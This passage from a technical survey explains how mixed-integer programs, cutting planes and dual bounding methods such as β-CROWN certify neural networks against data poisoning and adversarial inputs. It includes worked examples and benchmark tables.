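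At the first update, the weights are known, so each example's gradient depends only on that example, and the solver can in principle treat the examples separately. From the second update on, every example's gradient depends on the same unknown weights. More neurons probably also become unstable as the weight intervals widen.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training time roughly corresponds to the number of parameters. Their measurements for a single epoch at radius 0.01 support this only loosely. The last column gives each time divided by the number of solves, which is twice the number of parameters.

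| Layers × width | Parameters | Seconds | Milliseconds per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 27 | 0.75 | 14 |
| 2 × 10 | 52 | 1.24 | 12 |
| 4 × 5 | 87 | 6.24 | 36 |
| 2 × 20 | 102 | 4.79 | 23 |
| 6 × 5 | 147 | 22.1 | 75 |
| 2 × 30 | 152 | 27.7 | 91 |

From the smallest network to the largest, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 5.6 and the time by a factor of 37. The number of solves grows in proportion to the parameters, but each solve also takes longer. The four-layer network with 87 parameters takes longer than the two-layer network with 102. The epoch-by-epoch times are stronger evidence against the claim, since the time rose more than a thousandfold while the number of parameters stayed fixed. For planning a run, the radius and the number of updates matter at least as much as network size.

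Lorenz and colleagues also used a health survey with 14 categorical questions and small tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. The largest of these UCI datasets, on breast cancer, has 369 training cases and 30 features. A network with the same layout as before would have 662 parameters on this dataset and need 1,324 solves per update.

### The whole run in one program

A program can contain several updates at once to avoid losing precision between them. Abstract Gradient Training includes a version that solves over a sliding window of recent updates and keeps only intervals at the start of each window. Longer windows give tighter bounds but larger programs. The number of binary variables for hidden neurons is the number of neurons times the batch size times the number of updates. With 20 neurons and batches of 100, one update needs up to 2,000 and ten need up to 20,000. A hidden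 layer of 100 neurons would need six million for one pass over MNIST.

Sosnin and colleagues' exact formulation extends the window to the whole run and adds the test predictions. A binary variable for each training example indicates whether the attacker altered it, and the sum of these variables may not exceed $n$. The weights after each update are separate variables, linked by the forward pass, the backward pass and the update rule. The final weights are used in one more forward pass per test point, and another binary variable indicates the predicted class. The objective can be the number of test errors or, for an attacker who wants to prevent the model from converging, the total training loss.

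Each training example has only one set of altered values for the whole run, so the attacker can no longer change it between epochs. The program also keeps every relation between the weights. If the solver finishes, its solution gives both the worst possible attack and the exact certificate.

The formulation covers ReLU networks, but all the experiments use linear models, with a one-hour limit and eight processor threads per problem. The datasets are also small:

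| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two of its three species | classification | 80 | 20 |
| Diabetes | regression | 320 | 89 |
| Halfmoons | classification | 100 | 40 |

Halfmoons is the same kind of problem as Two-Moons. A straight line cannot separate its classes, so the researchers add polynomial features, for a total of nine inputs.

The program is hard to solve even for linear models, which have no ReLUs, because it multiplies altered inputs by weights that depend on earlier alterations. The hinge loss also needs a binary variable for each example in each update. On Iris, four epochs with batches of 20 give 16 updates, so the basic formulation has 320 binary variables for the hinge loss. It has another 160 for the attacker's choice of examples and labels, and 20 for the test predictions.

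On the diabetes data, the solver found the optimal attack for an attacker who can shift 50 of the 320 training labels by up to 0.5. This attack makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, where the attacker flips labels, the solver proved optimality within an hour only for fewer than six flips. For six or more, its upper bound on the number of errors is still a valid certificate, but the true worst case may have fewer errors.

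Flipped labels are an unusually easy case because the number of possible attacks is finite. With 100 labels, there are about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four and about 79 million ways to flip up to five. Retraining a small linear model is very fast, and Sosnin and colleagues note that exhaustive retraining can itself prove optimality for budgets of about four flips. The mixed-integer program therefore achieves little more than brute force on this problem. It is more useful when the attacker can change the features, which can take infinitely many values.

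### Closing the gap from both sides

Sosnin and colleagues developed three ways to speed up the solver. Two lower the upper bound on the damage an attack can do, and the third finds better attacks.

The first tightens the big-M constants for the test predictions. Suppose a test point belongs to class 1, which the model predicts when the score $z$ is not negative. If $U$ is the upper limit on $z$, the program requires $z\le Up$, where $p$ is the binary variable for class 1. When $z=1$, the prediction is correct, but with $U=10$ the relaxation allows $p=0.1$ and counts 0.9 of an error. With $U=2$, it counts at most half an error. Computing separate limits for each test point would mean solving two more programs per point, each about as hard as the original. The researchers instead add one auxiliary input that can equal any of the test points, and solve two programs for limits that hold for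 all of them. On Iris, this replaces 40 programs with two, so each can run for longer.

The second change applies when attackers can replace examples with arbitrary new ones. In the basic formulation, any training example might be a replacement, so all of them need limits wide enough for any possible input. The auxiliary-variable formulation keeps tight limits on the original examples and adds $n$ new examples with wide limits, where $n$ is the attacker's budget. Binary variables determine which original gradients the new gradients replace in each update. With 80 training examples and a budget of eight, eight examples need wide limits instead of 80.

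The third is a local search for better attacks. Once the attacker has fixed the altered data, training determines all the weights, so the solver wastes effort when it branches on variables inside the training run. The search takes the best attack so far, swaps a few altered examples for unaltered ones and retrains many candidate models in parallel on a GPU. It passes any improvement to the solver as a new incumbent. If it finds none, it tries larger swaps.

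Sosnin and colleagues tested these changes on Iris with eight replaced examples. The tighter constants and the auxiliary variables made the upper bound fall faster but hardly improved the attacks. Adding the local search produced strong attacks quickly, and the solver then needed much less time to prove optimality. This is a single problem, but the pattern is unsurprising because tighter constraints remove relaxed solutions and retraining finds real ones.

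In all these experiments, the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of the test points. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to using smaller datasets than the earlier studies did, so the result doesn't show that the methods fail in general. Because their own bounds start from the same relaxations, they are at least as tight, even when the solver runs out of time.

### Fixed seeds and other approaches

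Like the exact formulation, MIBP-Cert assumes a fixed random seed. Training with another seed could produce a model that the same alteration affects, and certifying that model requires a new computation. Sosnin and colleagues say that Abstract Gradient Training could relax this assumption, but would require more computation and give looser bounds.

The training settings must also be independent of the altered data. If the trainer chooses the learning rate by comparing results on those data, or ends training when the training loss stops falling, an attacker could influence the settings. The certificate would then cover only the settings the trainer ended up with. The trainer can avoid this by fixing the settings in advance or choosing them on separate, trusted data.

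The $\Sigma_2^P$ result of Marro and Lombardi does not obviously apply to exact certification of a training run, although Lorenz and colleagues cite it as the reason for their relaxation. The result concerns choosing robust weights. In certification, the training algorithm determines the weights, so anyone can check a proposed attack by rerunning the training.

Changing the training procedure can avoid the need to analyze gradient steps. One approach divides the data into fixed parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so an altered example can change only one vote. If 35 of 50 models choose one class and 15 the other, nine altered examples cannot change the result, regardless of the models' internals. This gives strong guarantees against attackers who alter a few examples arbitrarily, but not against small changes to every example, which could affect all the models.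 It also requires training many models, and it certifies their vote rather than a single network.

Sosnin and colleagues describe a recent method that gives exact certificates against altered labels for graph neural networks, which take sets of linked items as input. The method replaces the neural network with a linearised version that is exact only in the limit of infinite width. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses measures of the difference between probability distributions to certify against attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training. It cites a 2026 paper by Gosch, Chen and colleagues on certifying graph neural networks against changes to both labels and links.

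## Tightening the program with extra constraints

For a fixed network, an exact solver finds the same smallest margin whether its relaxation is tight or loose, but a loose relaxation makes it explore more nodes. Cuts can reduce that number by adding linear constraints that exclude some relaxed solutions but no true output of the network. A cut is redundant once every binary variable is 0 or 1, but the solver relaxes the undecided binaries at every node, where an extra constraint can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged. A higher minimum lets the solver discard a node sooner, along with up to $2^k$ on/off patterns if $k$ neurons are undecided.

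In the two-neuron network with $m=2.5-h_1-h_2$, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Adding the constraint $h_1+h_2\le 2$ would close the gap, but proving that constraint is the same as solving the original problem. Practical cuts must come from smaller problems, such as a linear program or the analysis of one neuron.

### Two programs per neuron

Optimisation-based bound tightening computes big-M constants by minimising and maximising each neuron's input. It goes through the layers in order, because tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the programs for the next. With relaxed binaries, the two programs per neuron are linear programs (LPs). If the binaries stay integer, the bounds are exact, but each program is NP-hard. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) also describes intermediate versions,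 including one that keeps the binaries of the earlier layers and leaves out all later layers.

Later layers become useful for tightening once the solver has an incumbent, because only inputs at least as bad as the incumbent still matter. In the two-neuron network, the limits of −2 and 2 are exact over the box, so ordinary tightening cannot improve them. But with an incumbent of 0.5, we can add the constraint $h_1+h_2\ge 2$ to the bounding programs. The relaxation implies $h_1+h_2\le x_1+2$, so $x_1$ cannot be negative, and the lower limit of both neurons rises from −2 to −1. A second round raises it to −0.5. The root bound rises from −0.5 to −0.17 after the first round and to 0.1 after the second, which certifies the network without branching.

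In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023), Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues trained 96 networks to classify digits and compared exact limits with LP limits and "naive" limits, which use one number for a whole layer and are looser than IBP. The LP limits were close to the exact ones and at worst twice as large, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons. The relative difference grew exponentially with depth.

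The researchers then used each set of limits to search for adversarial examples at radius 0.18, allowing an hour per problem. The solver proved optimality on the most problems with exact limits, but LP limits did better overall among problems that came within 1% of optimality. Even naive limits worked well on shallow networks, while exact limits were best on the deepest ones. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP limits as a rule of thumb. They also suggest a hybrid that uses naive limits in the first layers, LP limits in the middle and exact limits in the deepest layers.

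These comparisons leave out the time spent computing the limits, because it matters less when many programs share them. If the limits take $B$ seconds to compute and save $S$ seconds per program, the time saved equals the time spent after $B/S$ programs. In training with one program per rival class, at most nine programs can share the limits for an image before the weights change. Tightening therefore has to save at least a ninth of its own running time on each program. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that LP tightening scales badly to deep and large networks. Unless IBP settles some neurons first, a network with 4,804 ReLUs needs 9,608 linear programs per image.

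### Inequalities for a single neuron

The triangle relaxation is loose even with exact limits, because it depends only on the neuron's total input $s$, not on the individual inputs. At $x=(1,-1)$, the first neuron of the small network has $s=0$, so its true output is 0, but the triangle allows 1. The tightest convex relaxation would be exact at this point, because it is a corner of the box.

Anderson and colleagues show that the triangle relaxation's error can become arbitrarily large. If a neuron sums $n$ inputs that each range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, and half of them are at $-\gamma$ and half at $\gamma$, the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to $\gamma n/2$, which is 39.2 for 784 inputs and $\gamma=0.1$.

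They remove this error with inequalities that treat the inputs separately. Let the neuron's input be $s=b+\sum_k w_kx_k$, where each $x_k$ has a lower and an upper limit. Let $\ell_k$ be the limit at which $w_kx_k$ is smallest and $u_k$ the one at which it is largest. Now choose any subset $I$ of the inputs. If the neuron is on, its output is $s$, and replacing the terms outside $I$ by their largest values gives

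$$h\le b+\sum_{k\in I}w_kx_k+\sum_{k\notin I}w_ku_k .$$

If the neuron is off, its output is zero, and therefore

$$h\le \sum_{k\in I}w_k(x_k-\ell_k),$$

because no term on the right is negative. The binary $a$ combines the two cases into one linear inequality:

$$h\le\sum_{k\in I}w_k\big(x_k-\ell_k(1-a)\big)+a\Big(b+\sum_{k\notin I}w_ku_k\Big).$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the first case and $a=0$ the second. If $I$ contains every input, the constraint becomes the big-M constraint $h\le s-\underline s(1-a)$, and if $I$ is empty, it becomes $h\le\overline s\,a$. The other subsets give new constraints. Anderson and colleagues prove that the constraints for all subsets, together with $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge s$, are the tightest possible formulation for one neuron over a box. Every corner of the relaxation then has an integer $a$.

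A neuron with 784 inputs has $2^{784}$ such inequalities, too many to list, but the solver only has to add one that its current relaxed solution violates. Each input $k$ contributes $w_k(x_k-\ell_k(1-a))$ to the right-hand side if it belongs to $I$, and $w_ku_ka$ if it doesn't. The contributions don't affect each other, so choosing the smaller one for each input, at the current values of $x$ and $a$, gives the tightest inequality at that point. This takes 784 comparisons. If $h$ is above the resulting limit, the solver adds the inequality and solves the relaxation again. Otherwise, the solution satisfies all $2^{784}$ inequalities.

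### The two-neuron network without branching

The relaxed optimum of the two-neuron network is $x=(1,0)$, with $h_1=h_2=1.5$ and $a_1=a_2=0.75$. For the first neuron, the comparisons are:

| Input | Contribution inside $I$ | Contribution outside $I$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.25 | 0.75 | outside |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | inside |

The smaller contributions add up to 1, which is below the relaxed output of 1.5, so the inequality for $I=\{x_2\}$ is violated. It reads

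$$h_1\le x_2+(1-a_1)+a_1=1+x_2 .$$

The same steps for the second neuron give $h_2\le 1-x_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $h_1+h_2\le 2$, which raises the root bound to 0.5. This equals the incumbent value, so the solver finishes without branching.

Both inequalities are necessary. With only the first, the relaxed optimum moves to $x=(1,1)$, where $h_1=2$ and the triangle still allows $h_2=1$, so the bound stays at −0.5. A cut can therefore still be useful even if adding it alone leaves the root bound unchanged.

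### Gains on digit networks

Anderson and colleagues tested their inequalities on two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs each, one trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. For 100 images per network, they minimised the margin against a random rival class at radius 0.1, with a 30-minute limit. They compared the inequalities with Gurobi's own general-purpose cuts and with a formulation that gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. This formulation is as tight per neuron as the inequalities, but it makes the program much larger. The table lists average times and remaining gaps as shifted geometric means, which give less weight to extreme values.

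| Program | Ordinary training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 1,800 s, gap 125.6% | 1,646 s, gap 21.5% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 s, gap 6.0% | 435 s, gap 1.8% |
| Copied inputs | 890 s, gap 1.3% | 1,120 s, gap 3.0% |
| Big-M, single-neuron inequalities | 174 s, gap 0.5% | 9 s, gap 0% |

Solving with the inequalities was about seven times as fast as with Gurobi's cuts on the first network and 47 times as fast on the second. These ratios probably understate the gain, because Gurobi's cuts left 79 images unsolved on the first network and 30 on the second, and each counts as only 30 minutes. Regularisation also helped greatly, by raising the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73%. Both networks are small, and even nine seconds per program is too slow for 54 million solves.

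The inequalities are the tightest possible only for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. Beyond the first layer, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons that all depend on the same image, so the combined program can still be loose.

Anderson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the maximum of several scores, which appears in the program that covers all rivals at once. Suppose two rival scores are $10v$ and $9v+0.5$, where $v$ is a hidden value between 0 and 1. Bounding each score separately limits the second score's lead over the first to 9.5. Bounding the difference, $0.5-v$, limits it to 0.5, which is a much tighter big-M constant.

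For networks with hidden sigmoids, *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) derives the tightest single-neuron relaxation for S-shaped activations. The formula is recursive and needs at most a single one-dimensional calculation per input.

### Partitioning the inputs

Copying the inputs adds many variables. A layer of 100 neurons with 784 inputs each needs 78,400 copies. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (Tsay et al., 2021) divides each neuron's inputs into groups and copies only the weighted sum of each group. With two groups per neuron, the same layer needs 200 copies.

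A single group gives the big-M relaxation, and one group per input gives the tightest single-neuron relaxation. In the two-neuron network, moving from one group to two therefore raises the root bound from −0.5 to 0.5. With hundreds of inputs, the number of groups trades off tightness against the size of the program. Each group's sum also needs limits. Tsay and colleagues can tighten each limit by solving a linear program, so more groups also mean more linear programs. According to Plate and colleagues, the partitioned version performed better in some of Tsay and colleagues' applications.

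### Constraints that link several neurons

Sometimes the looseness comes from the relation between neurons. Take a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, with

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x+0.5),\qquad m=0.1+h_2-h_1 .$$

The second neuron's output $h_2$ is never smaller than the first's, $h_1$, so the true margin is at least 0.1. But at $x=-0.5$ the triangle relaxations allow $h_1=0.25$ and $h_2=0$, which gives a margin of −0.15. The inequalities of Anderson and colleagues do not tighten this relaxation, because a neuron with one input has only two subsets, and these give the big-M constraints. Adding the constraint $h_1\le h_2$ restores the exact bound of 0.1.

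Carrasco and Muñoz note that the tightest relaxation of many neurons together is usually intractable, so multi-neuron methods work with small groups from the same layer. The verifier MN-BaB uses such constraints within branch and bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports that MN-BaB certified 35% of the images on one colour-image network, with an average time of 140 seconds, while β-CROWN, a verifier without extra cuts, certified 42.5% in about five seconds. The comparison shows that a verifier with tighter constraints can certify fewer images than one that searches faster, but it does not isolate the effect of the constraints, because the MN-BaB figures come from an earlier publication with a longer time limit and the two verifiers differ in other ways.

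### Cuts from a solver and from closed branches

MIP solvers generate cuts with general-purpose methods that don't rely on the program describing a neural network. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which takes these cuts from a MIP solver and uses them in a branch-and-bound search on a GPU. The search computes its bounds with a fast dual method instead of solving linear programs. The main weakness is that on a large network the MIP solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

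BICCOS, the method that *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* proposes, derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the solver has proved that the margin is positive whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. An adversarial example must then have at least one of them on, so

$$a_1+a_3\ge 1 .$$

On its own, this cut doesn't help the rest of the search. If the solver split on neuron 1 first, every node on the other side already has $a_1=1$ and satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound and computing the bound again. If switching neuron 3 off is enough by itself, the cut becomes $a_3=1$, which also applies where neuron 1 is on. Before the main search, BICCOS also explores several shallow trees that start with different splits, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the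 others.

The table shows the percentage of images certified and the average time for three networks that were difficult for earlier verifiers. The radius is 0.3 for the digits and 2/255 for the colour images, and the time limit is 200 seconds.

| Network | β-CROWN, no extra cuts | GCP-CROWN, solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 75.5%, 13.4 s | 76.5% |
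| Colour, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5%, 4.8 s | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 48.5%, 10.3 s | 53.0% |
| Colour, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s | 49.0%, 10.1 s | 54.5%, 17.8 s | 65.0% |

The average times rise partly because the extra images are harder. On two benchmarks whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, the solver's cuts did not increase the number of cases verified. GCP-CROWN verified 119 and 134 cases, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. BICCOS verified 125 and 140, in less time on average.

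Training needs a stricter rule for deriving these cuts. BICCOS closes a branch once its margin is provably positive, so its cuts can exclude safe inputs. For a robust network, they may exclude every input, including the worst one, where training computes its gradient. In the two-neuron network, the branch with $h_1$ off has a bound of 0.5, so BICCOS could require $a_1=1$, which would exclude the true minimum if it lay in that branch. A solver minimizing the margin can safely derive cuts only from branches whose bound has reached the incumbent. Fewer branches meet this condition, so exact training would probably gain less from the cuts than the published results show.

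### When tightening takes longer than it saves

Each cut adds a constraint to the relaxation that the solver must solve at every later node. If a set of cuts halves the number of nodes but triples the time per node, the solve takes 50% longer. Adding only violated inequalities and removing cuts that no longer affect the solution both limit this slowdown.

In their experiments on small two-input networks, Plate and colleagues also counted how many problems became solvable within 300 seconds. The solving times in the table compare only problems that the solver finished both with and without the change, and exclude the time spent on bounding.

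| Change | Solved without → with | Solving time, relative |
|---|---|---|
| LP bound tightening | 911 → 912 of 1,080 | 57% |
| Rescaled weights | 303 → 307 of 360 | 94% |
| Rescaled weights and LP tightening | 303 → 299 of 360 | 47% |
| L1 regularisation, strength 0.00001 | 151 → 352 of 360 | 11% |
| Dropout of 10% in training | 217 → 146 of 240 | 583% |

LP tightening sped up the problems that were already solvable but made almost no others solvable. Changing the training had a far larger effect. L1 regularisation made most of the hard problems easy, but it reduced accuracy when it was strong. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, made the problems much harder.

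Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. The network still computes the same function, and the constants shrink to 39% of their size on average. However, the neuron's output shrinks by the same factor as its limits, so apart from rounding the relaxation is equivalent to the old one, which explains why the time hardly changed. The size of the constants is therefore a poor measure of tightness unless the units stay the same. The equivalence also casts doubt on the apparent benefit of combining rescaling with LP tightening. The test of that combination left out networks with clipped ReLUs, on which LP tightening improves the limits less, so the 47% and 57% come from different sets of networks.

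A solver log usually includes the root bound, the node count, the incumbent, the simplex iterations (the steps of the linear-programming method) and the elapsed time. You can use these figures, along with a separate timer for the bounding programs, to work out which kind of tightening to change.

| Sign | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Root bound far below the incumbent, and many nodes | loose relaxation | tighter limits or single-neuron inequalities |
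| Root bound still unchanged after several rounds of cuts | cuts that do not affect the margin | fewer rounds, or constraints that link neurons |
| More iterations per node, but about as many nodes | too many cuts | removal of inactive cuts |
| Long bounding stage, then a very short search | too much bound tightening | IBP first, then LPs only for neurons that are still unstable |
| Reported minimum above the margin of a known attack | invalid limits or cuts | new limits and cuts for the current weights |

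### After a weight update

Cuts, like big-M constants, can become invalid when the weights change. Suppose an update changes the first neuron's weights in the small network from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.2). The neuron's output at $x=(1,1)$ becomes 2.1, but the old cut $h_1\le 1+x_2$ allows at most 2. A solver that kept the cut would exclude this input and could report a minimum margin that is too high.

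The training loop can still reuse the choice of subset. The formula for the single-neuron inequalities is valid for every subset $I$ under any weights, as long as the limits on the neuron's inputs are current. With $I=\{x_2\}$, the new weights give

$$h_1\le 1.2\,x_2+1.2-0.3\,a_1 ,$$

which allows the true output of 2.1 at $(1,1)$. After a small update, the old subsets are probably still good choices, so the solver can begin with their inequalities and skip some rounds of searching for violated ones. A cut from a closed branch requires a new bound calculation to show that the branch still closes. General-purpose cuts from a MIP solver have no such simple formula in terms of the weights, so it is safer to discard them after each update.

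## Bounding the worst case with first-order methods

Branch and bound spends most of its time computing lower bounds. A general-purpose linear-programming (LP) solver finds the exact optimum of each relaxation, but it runs on CPUs and slows down badly on large networks. First-order methods use only gradients and matrix products, the same operations as training, so a GPU can compute many bounds in one batch. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) process all the neurons of a layer in parallel, across 200 to 300 nodes of the search tree at once. Their methods may stop short of the relaxation's optimum, but every intermediate result is a valid bound.

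### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Let $v$ collect the input and all the neuron values, and write the constraints of a relaxation as $g_i(v)\le 0$. Give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ and define

$$d(\lambda)=\min_{v\in V}\Big[m(v)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(v)\Big],$$

where $V$ is a simple set that contains every true network output, such as a box given by the neuron limits. At a true output no $g_i(v)$ is positive, so the bracket is at most the margin $m(v)$. The minimum over the larger set $V$ can only be lower still. Therefore $d(\lambda)$ never exceeds the smallest true margin, whatever nonnegative multipliers we choose. This property is called weak duality, and the multipliers are the dual variables.

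$d(\lambda)$ is easy to compute when the bracket is linear and $V$ is a box, because we can set each variable to its lower or upper limit according to the sign of its coefficient.

In the two-neuron network with $m=2.5-h_1-h_2$, the plain relaxation implies $h_1+h_2\le x_1+2$, and the two cuts from the previous section imply $h_1+h_2\le 2$. Put weight $\mu$ on the cuts and $1-\mu$ on the plain relaxation, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The bracket becomes

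$$2.5-h_1-h_2+(1-\mu)(h_1+h_2-x_1-2)+\mu(h_1+h_2-2)=0.5-(1-\mu)\,x_1 .$$

The hidden values cancel, and the minimum over the box is at $x_1=1$, so the margin is at least $-0.5+\mu$. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is 1, so gradient ascent from $\mu=0$ with steps of 0.2 gives bounds of −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The last bound, at $\mu=0.6$, is positive and therefore certifies the network before the ascent reaches the exact value of 0.5 at $\mu=1$.

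Poor multipliers make the bound looser, but it remains valid. With multipliers of 0.5 on the plain relaxation and 0.3 on the cuts, the hidden values no longer cancel, so each moves to its upper limit of 2 and the bound is −0.4. For the same reason, multipliers from before a weight update still give a valid bound afterwards if the calculation uses the new weights, limits and cuts.

A solver can find a good bound without finding a worst input. At $\mu=1$ the bracket equals 0.5 for every $x$, so the minimisation could return $(-1,0)$, where the true margin is 2.5. De Palma and colleagues run the network on the input their solver returns, which gives a valid incumbent but not always a good one. Exact training therefore needs a separate search for the worst input.

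### Linear bounds passed backwards

CROWN is a bounding method that replaces the hidden layers with linear functions, starting from the output. The margin is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer. For an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, CROWN substitutes the upper line of the triangle relaxation. For a positive coefficient, it substitutes the lower bound

$$h\ge\alpha s,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

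Multiplying by the layer's weights then expresses the bound in terms of the previous layer. CROWN repeats this until the bound is a linear function of the input, which is easy to minimise over the box.

The one-input network from the previous section shows why the slope $\alpha$ matters. Its neurons are $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x+0.5)$, its margin is $0.1+h_2-h_1$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The substitutions give

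$$m\ge 0.1+\alpha(x+0.5)-\frac{x+1}{2}.$$

A common rule sets $\alpha=1$ when a neuron's upper limit is further from zero than its lower limit, as it is here. This gives a bound of −0.4. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives −0.9, and the best slope, $\alpha=0.5$, gives −0.15, which equals the LP bound.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. The slope is itself a multiplier in disguise, since $h\ge\alpha s$ combines $h\ge s$ with weight $\alpha$ and $h\ge 0$ with weight $1-\alpha$.

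### Multipliers for branching decisions

Splitting on a neuron constrains its input, but CROWN cannot use that constraint when it minimises over the box. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each split its own multiplier, $\beta\ge 0$.

Suppose the search switches off the second neuron in the one-input network, which requires $x+0.5\le 0$. The margin is now $0.1-h_1$. Without the constraint, CROWN puts $x$ at 1 and obtains −0.9. With a multiplier, the bound is the minimum of

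$$0.1-\frac{x+1}{2}+\beta(x+0.5),$$

which rises to −0.15 at $\beta=0.5$. The true minimum in this branch is 0.1. A solver that recomputed the first neuron's limits for $x\le -0.5$ would find it always off and reach that value.

The solver can also use the multipliers to detect branches that contain no inputs. Switching the first neuron on requires $x\ge 0$, which contradicts $x\le -0.5$. If both constraints get the same multiplier $\beta$, their penalties add up to $0.5\beta$ at every $x$. The bound is then $-0.9+0.5\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases, so the solver can discard the branch. Plain CROWN cannot detect such branches, so a complete verifier built on it needs an LP solver to check for them.

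Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN's best bound equals the LP optimum when the neuron limits are fixed. An LP solver has to treat these limits as constants, but β-CROWN can also adjust the multipliers that determine them, and so can find a tighter bound than that LP. This larger optimisation problem is not concave, so gradient ascent may not reach the optimum, but every result is still a valid bound.

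### Separate layers and selected cuts

Lagrangian decomposition gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share, with a multiplier on the difference between the copies. In the two-neuron network, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the ReLUs' copies of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. With the same multiplier $r$ on both differences, the bracket is

$$2.5+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(r s_i-\max(0,s_i)\big)-2r x_1 .$$

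Each copy can move separately between −2 and 2. At $r=0$ the copies have no connection to the input, and the bound is −1.5, the same as IBP's. Raising $r$ penalises disagreement and lifts the bound to a peak of −0.5 at $r=0.5$. In a deeper network the problem splits into one small minimisation per layer, each with a closed-form solution.

A dual solver that used the single-neuron inequalities of Anderson and colleagues would need a multiplier for each of the exponentially many subsets of inputs. De Palma and colleagues avoid this in two ways.

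Their Active Set solver first optimises multipliers for the big-M constraints, then adds a few for the inequalities. The derivative of the bound with respect to a multiplier equals the violation of its constraint. The most violated inequality therefore has the most promising new multiplier, and the solver finds it with the same input-by-input comparison as before. Each added multiplier increases memory use.

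The Saddle Point solver is a Frank–Wolfe-type method, which moves a fraction of the way towards a corner of the feasible set at each step. The solver caps the sum of each neuron's multipliers, so at a corner at most one inequality per neuron has a nonzero multiplier. It stores only certain weighted sums of the multipliers, which keeps memory proportional to the size of the network. A cap that is too low can exclude the best multipliers and loosen the bound.

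### Speed against a linear-programming solver

De Palma and colleagues compared bounds on a colour-image network with standard training, using 2,567 test images and a radius of 5/255. Two first-order solvers for the triangle relaxation nearly matched the bounds from Gurobi's LP in about a tenth of the time. After 600 iterations, Active Set gave better bounds on average than Gurobi with one added inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set was also faster than Gurobi when both ran on a CPU, so the GPU explains only part of the speedup.

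The next table shows how well these bounds work inside an exact search. It covers 100 verification problems on a colour-image network with 3,172 ReLUs, under a one-hour time limit. All the methods except the MIP use the same rule for choosing which neuron to split.

| Source of the bounds | Average seconds | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi MIP with single-neuron inequalities | 3,228 | 226 | 82% |
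| LP solver, triangle relaxation | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Gurobi LP, one inequality per neuron | 949 | 1,572 | 15% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 884 | 82,699 | 22% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 | 9,472 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |

β-CROWN processed about 2,250 subproblems per second, while the LP solver took more than two seconds for each one. A better splitting rule reduced β-CROWN's average to 118 seconds and its timeouts to 3%. The second and last rows come from Wang and colleagues' comparison and the others from De Palma and colleagues', so differences in hardware account for some of the gap. The problems are also harder than typical test images, because the benchmark's creators tuned each radius to make verification difficult.

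More iterations do not always help. On this network, a version of Active Set that uses a cheaper solver for easy nodes took 415 seconds with 100 iterations per hard node, 360 seconds with 600, and 463 seconds with 1,650. On a network twice as wide, 100 iterations were best.

De Palma and colleagues decide which nodes are hard by estimating the size of the remaining tree. If the bound is −1 and each split raises it by 0.1 on average, the search needs about ten more levels, or 2,047 nodes. A tighter method that immediately raises the bound by 0.3 leaves seven levels, or 255 nodes. The tighter method is worth using if it takes less than eight times as long per node.

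*Fit-LRP* (2026) reports that computing the final bound with exact linear programming on a CPU can outperform GPU branch and bound on the slowest problems in its safety tests for control systems. The method does not yet support GPUs.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better optimisation cannot raise a bound above the optimum of its relaxation. On the one-input network, α-CROWN reaches −0.15, but the true minimum is 0.1, and no choice of slope reaches it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large class of methods cannot exceed the best bound from relaxing each activation separately. For ReLUs, that bound comes from the triangle relaxation, using the tightest limits on each ReLU's input that the same relaxation can supply.

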